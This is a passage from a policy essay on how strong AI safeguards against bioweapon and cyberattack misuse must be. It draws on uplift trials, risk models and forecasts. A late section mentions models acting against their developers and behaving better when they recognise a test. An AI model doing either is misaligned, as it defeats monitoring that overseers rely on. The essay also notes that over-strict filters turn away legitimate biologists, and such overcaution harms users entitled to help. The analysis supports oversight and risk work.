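Official records also miss attempts, as Righetti (2025) explains in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. American state and local authorities do not have to report every ideologically motivated plot they stop, and police may choose not to publicise a case. For one poison, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the true rate of people intending to use it was above ten a year, more than 30 times as high. If the estimate of 20 groups were too low by a factor of 30, the true number would be 600, and the required strength would rise from 90 to about 99.7 percent.

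Righetti expects this uncertainty to be harder to reduce than most, though he thinks government agencies with private information may be able to do more. Past attempts may also be a poor guide to future ones, because terrorists' aims and preferred weapons change, and an easier method might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

#### How much a model helps

Researchers can measure this input by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions, on five tasks that together resemble a procedure for producing a virus. The researchers gave 76 of them the internet without AI, and the other 77 the internet plus the leading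 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that is not statistically significant. But the AI group got further through most of the procedures and had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

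The worked example assumed that a model makes success ten times as likely. The next table uses the figures from the trial instead and keeps everything else the same, including the 200 groups.

| How many times as likely success becomes | Deaths added without safeguards | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end of the range) | None | None |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 420 | 79% |
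| 2.62 (high end) | 1,620 | 94% |
| 10 (invented figure) | 9,000 | 99% |

On these figures a 90 percent safeguard might well be enough, but the trial measured something narrower than the chance of a successful attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one project. Gains on separate steps can also multiply. If a plot had five independent steps and a model made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole plot would be almost six times as likely to succeed.

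So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The models tested are also well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

AI seems to help more with computer work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

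In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon staff, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model helps people with limited training plan attacks. Participants wrote plans with a model or with only an ordinary search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were written with the model. The researchers confirmed that the model made a material difference in only one of four weapon categories. The study shows how to decide in advance what counts as a difference, but a high grade for a plan doesn't show that the attack would succeed. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that uncertain biological data and the hands-on knowledge required for laboratory work also make AI's contribution hard to quantify.

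#### Models of the whole risk

Righetti estimates expected deaths from attacks by individuals or very small groups. Much like the worked example, he combines six inputs: the number of people with various kinds of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would get past other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. In his central estimate, a future AI system that coached people through both laboratory work and planning would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if developers added no safeguards.

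His evidence is strongest on how many people have the relevant training and how deadly epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would try and whether a suitable pathogen exists. His 90 percent range for the higher figure is therefore wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. To meet the invented limit of 90 deaths, safeguards would have to remove 91 percent of an increase of 1,000 deaths, 99.25 percent of an increase of 12,000, or 99.97 percent of an increase of 300,000.

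Cyberattacks should be easier to model than biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that cyber experts can base their estimates on decades of incident records, whereas experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have never happened. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends developing methods on cyber risk before using them for other dangers.

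*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. It uses the general method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI models score better on hacking benchmarks, but only for one kind of attack. Chatbots playing the part of experts supplied estimates for all nine kinds.

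In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so the number of attempts is hard to estimate even for cybercrime. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

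### The threat may be unknown or secret

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that nobody can yet base estimates of the risk of AI-assisted weapons on solid real-world statistics, which is why the company did not set a numerical target. Anthropic instead committed to identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting "significant obstacles" in the way. When it made this commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company wanted to end that.

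This is a reasonable response to poor evidence, and it still begins with an outside threat. But an engineer can't tell from the word "significant" when the obstacle is large enough. A company that declines to estimate the number of attackers still makes an assumption about that number. With the other inputs from the example, if its safeguard removes 90 percent of the harm and the limit is 90 deaths, release is acceptable only if at most 20 groups attempt an attack. If the company writes this assumption down, someone with better information can correct it.

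Secrecy is easier to deal with. Nuclear regulators give plant operators a description of the attacker without sharing the intelligence behind it. A government could likewise tell AI companies to plan for 200 groups of a certain skill without naming any of them. The drawback is that the public would have to trust the government's figure, though auditors with security clearance could check it.

### A company knows its own models best

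This is true, and some of what the lab knows is indispensable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months. An outsider who worked out how strong those classifiers needed to be could not have known that they were switched off for some users. Hypothetically, if a filter removes 99 percent of the harm from the use it covers, but covers only 95 percent of dangerous use, it removes about 94 percent of the harm overall.

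With such knowledge, a company can judge how strong its safeguard is. To decide how strong the safeguard should be, the company also needs to know how many attackers there are and how much damage they could do, and it has no special expertise in either. The limit of 90 deaths, by contrast, is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the people who might die have a better claim to make it than the company that profits from the model.

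### Fear can inflate the threat

Good evidence supports this objection. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the trial with novices before it was known. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual 5.2 percent. Virologists expected 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16 percent.

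News reports can add to the fear. WDBO described the work in Anthropic's threat report as research that "could have led to" biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* made the much stronger claim that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons.

Exaggerating a threat can lead to strict filters that turn away biologists with legitimate questions, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf". A planner who chooses a pessimistic value for every input can exaggerate without noticing. If four inputs are multiplied together and each is twice its true value, the estimate of harm is 16 times too high.

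But forecasters can correct written estimates. After learning the result of the trial, 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters again estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A company that has never stated its fears as numbers can't use a trial to correct them in this way.

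The forecasters also revealed a weakness in the worked example. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, because laboratory work is only one of several obstacles. By the forecasters' standard, a company that put a fivefold gain in laboratory skill straight into the formula would overestimate the danger.

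Estimates may also be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, and a company has a financial reason to prefer a low estimate. In the earlier survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median biology or biosecurity expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent when experts assumed that AI models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

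### People may ignore a standard that nobody can meet

A company that can remove 90 percent of the harm might give up if someone demands 99.9 percent. It might also reinterpret the requirement so that its existing safeguard meets it, or drop the commitment when competitors refuse to follow. Anthropic's withdrawal of its unconditional pledge in February 2026 shows that this worry is more than theoretical.

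The company can, however, treat the requirement as a fixed measure of how far it has to go, without promising to reach 99 percent by a certain date. It can set nearer targets, such as halving the remaining 900 deaths within a year, and it can also meet the limit by other means, such as narrowing access to the model. If no developer can meet the limit, the public learns that releasing the model to everyone would cause more harm than it had agreed to accept. Legislators might then decide that the model's benefits justify 900 deaths a year, but they would have to defend that number openly.

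The objection is harder to answer if the requirement is wrong. If the true number of groups is 20, a law requiring 99 percent could needlessly keep a useful model off the market for years. A binding rule therefore needs better evidence than a planning target does, and it needs to be quick to change.

### Some dangers come from the model itself

When a model acts against its developer's wishes, there is no foreign organization for an intelligence agency to watch. OpenAI's models, for example, caused the July 2026 incident without any outside attacker. Most of the evidence about this kind of danger therefore has to come from inside the company.

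The same calculation works if the model takes the attacker's place. The number of attempts becomes the number of tasks the company gives the model, and the chance of success becomes the chance that the model does something seriously harmful during a task. The company knows the first number exactly and can estimate the second. Suppose it monitors three million tasks and sees no harmful action. If the tasks are independent and the monitors miss nothing, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. If it then runs a billion tasks a year, there could still be up to 1,000 harmful actions annually.

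To judge whether that is too many, the company has to look outside again. The same action might hurt no one in a sealed test environment but kill people on a hospital's network. The estimate also becomes unreliable if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or if the next model behaves differently. So for these dangers the company supplies more of the inputs, less reliably, but still has to set the limit by the harm to other people.

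### Setting the requirement and the promise separately

Several of these objections are weaker if one group decides what safety requires and another decides what the company can do. A mixed procedure might have four steps.

1. A body outside the company, with access to intelligence, describes the attackers and sets the limit on added harm. It calculates how strong the safeguards must be, and gives a range where the inputs are uncertain.
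2. The company states what its safeguards achieve, with test results, and what it would cost to do better.
3. The company publishes the gap and says how it will close it.
4. A rule agreed in advance determines whether the company may release the model widely, release it to fewer people, or must wait.

In the example, the outside body might require 90 percent if there are 20 groups and 99 percent if there are 200. The company would report 90 percent, so the published gap would range from zero to 810 deaths a year above the limit. Readers would see that most of the disagreement is about the number of groups.

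A published gap might help attackers choose a target. Anthropic faces a similar problem with its safety goals, so it removes details of its current protections from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and gives the full version to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. A company could likewise announce that its safeguards let through up to ten times too much harm without explaining which trick defeats them.

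A company might also use disclosure as a substitute for protection, publishing the gap and releasing the model anyway. The fourth step is meant to prevent this. Anthropic's two columns come close to the first three steps, and its February 2026 Risk Report connects its assessments of both weapons threats to its recommendations for the industry. But Anthropic writes both columns itself, sets no numerical limit and has no rule that a gap must delay a release.

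An outside body can also make mistakes or give in to pressure from the companies, so it should describe the attackers before it hears what the safeguards cost. The NRC adopted this sequence after GAO's audit. Until such a body exists, an outside reviewer could check the work of separate teams inside the company.

The procedure also needs fresh measurements. If a new trial with current models showed that they made success ten times as likely, the requirement in the example would return to 99 percent, and a company that had relaxed its safeguards because of the 2025 result would have to tighten them again.
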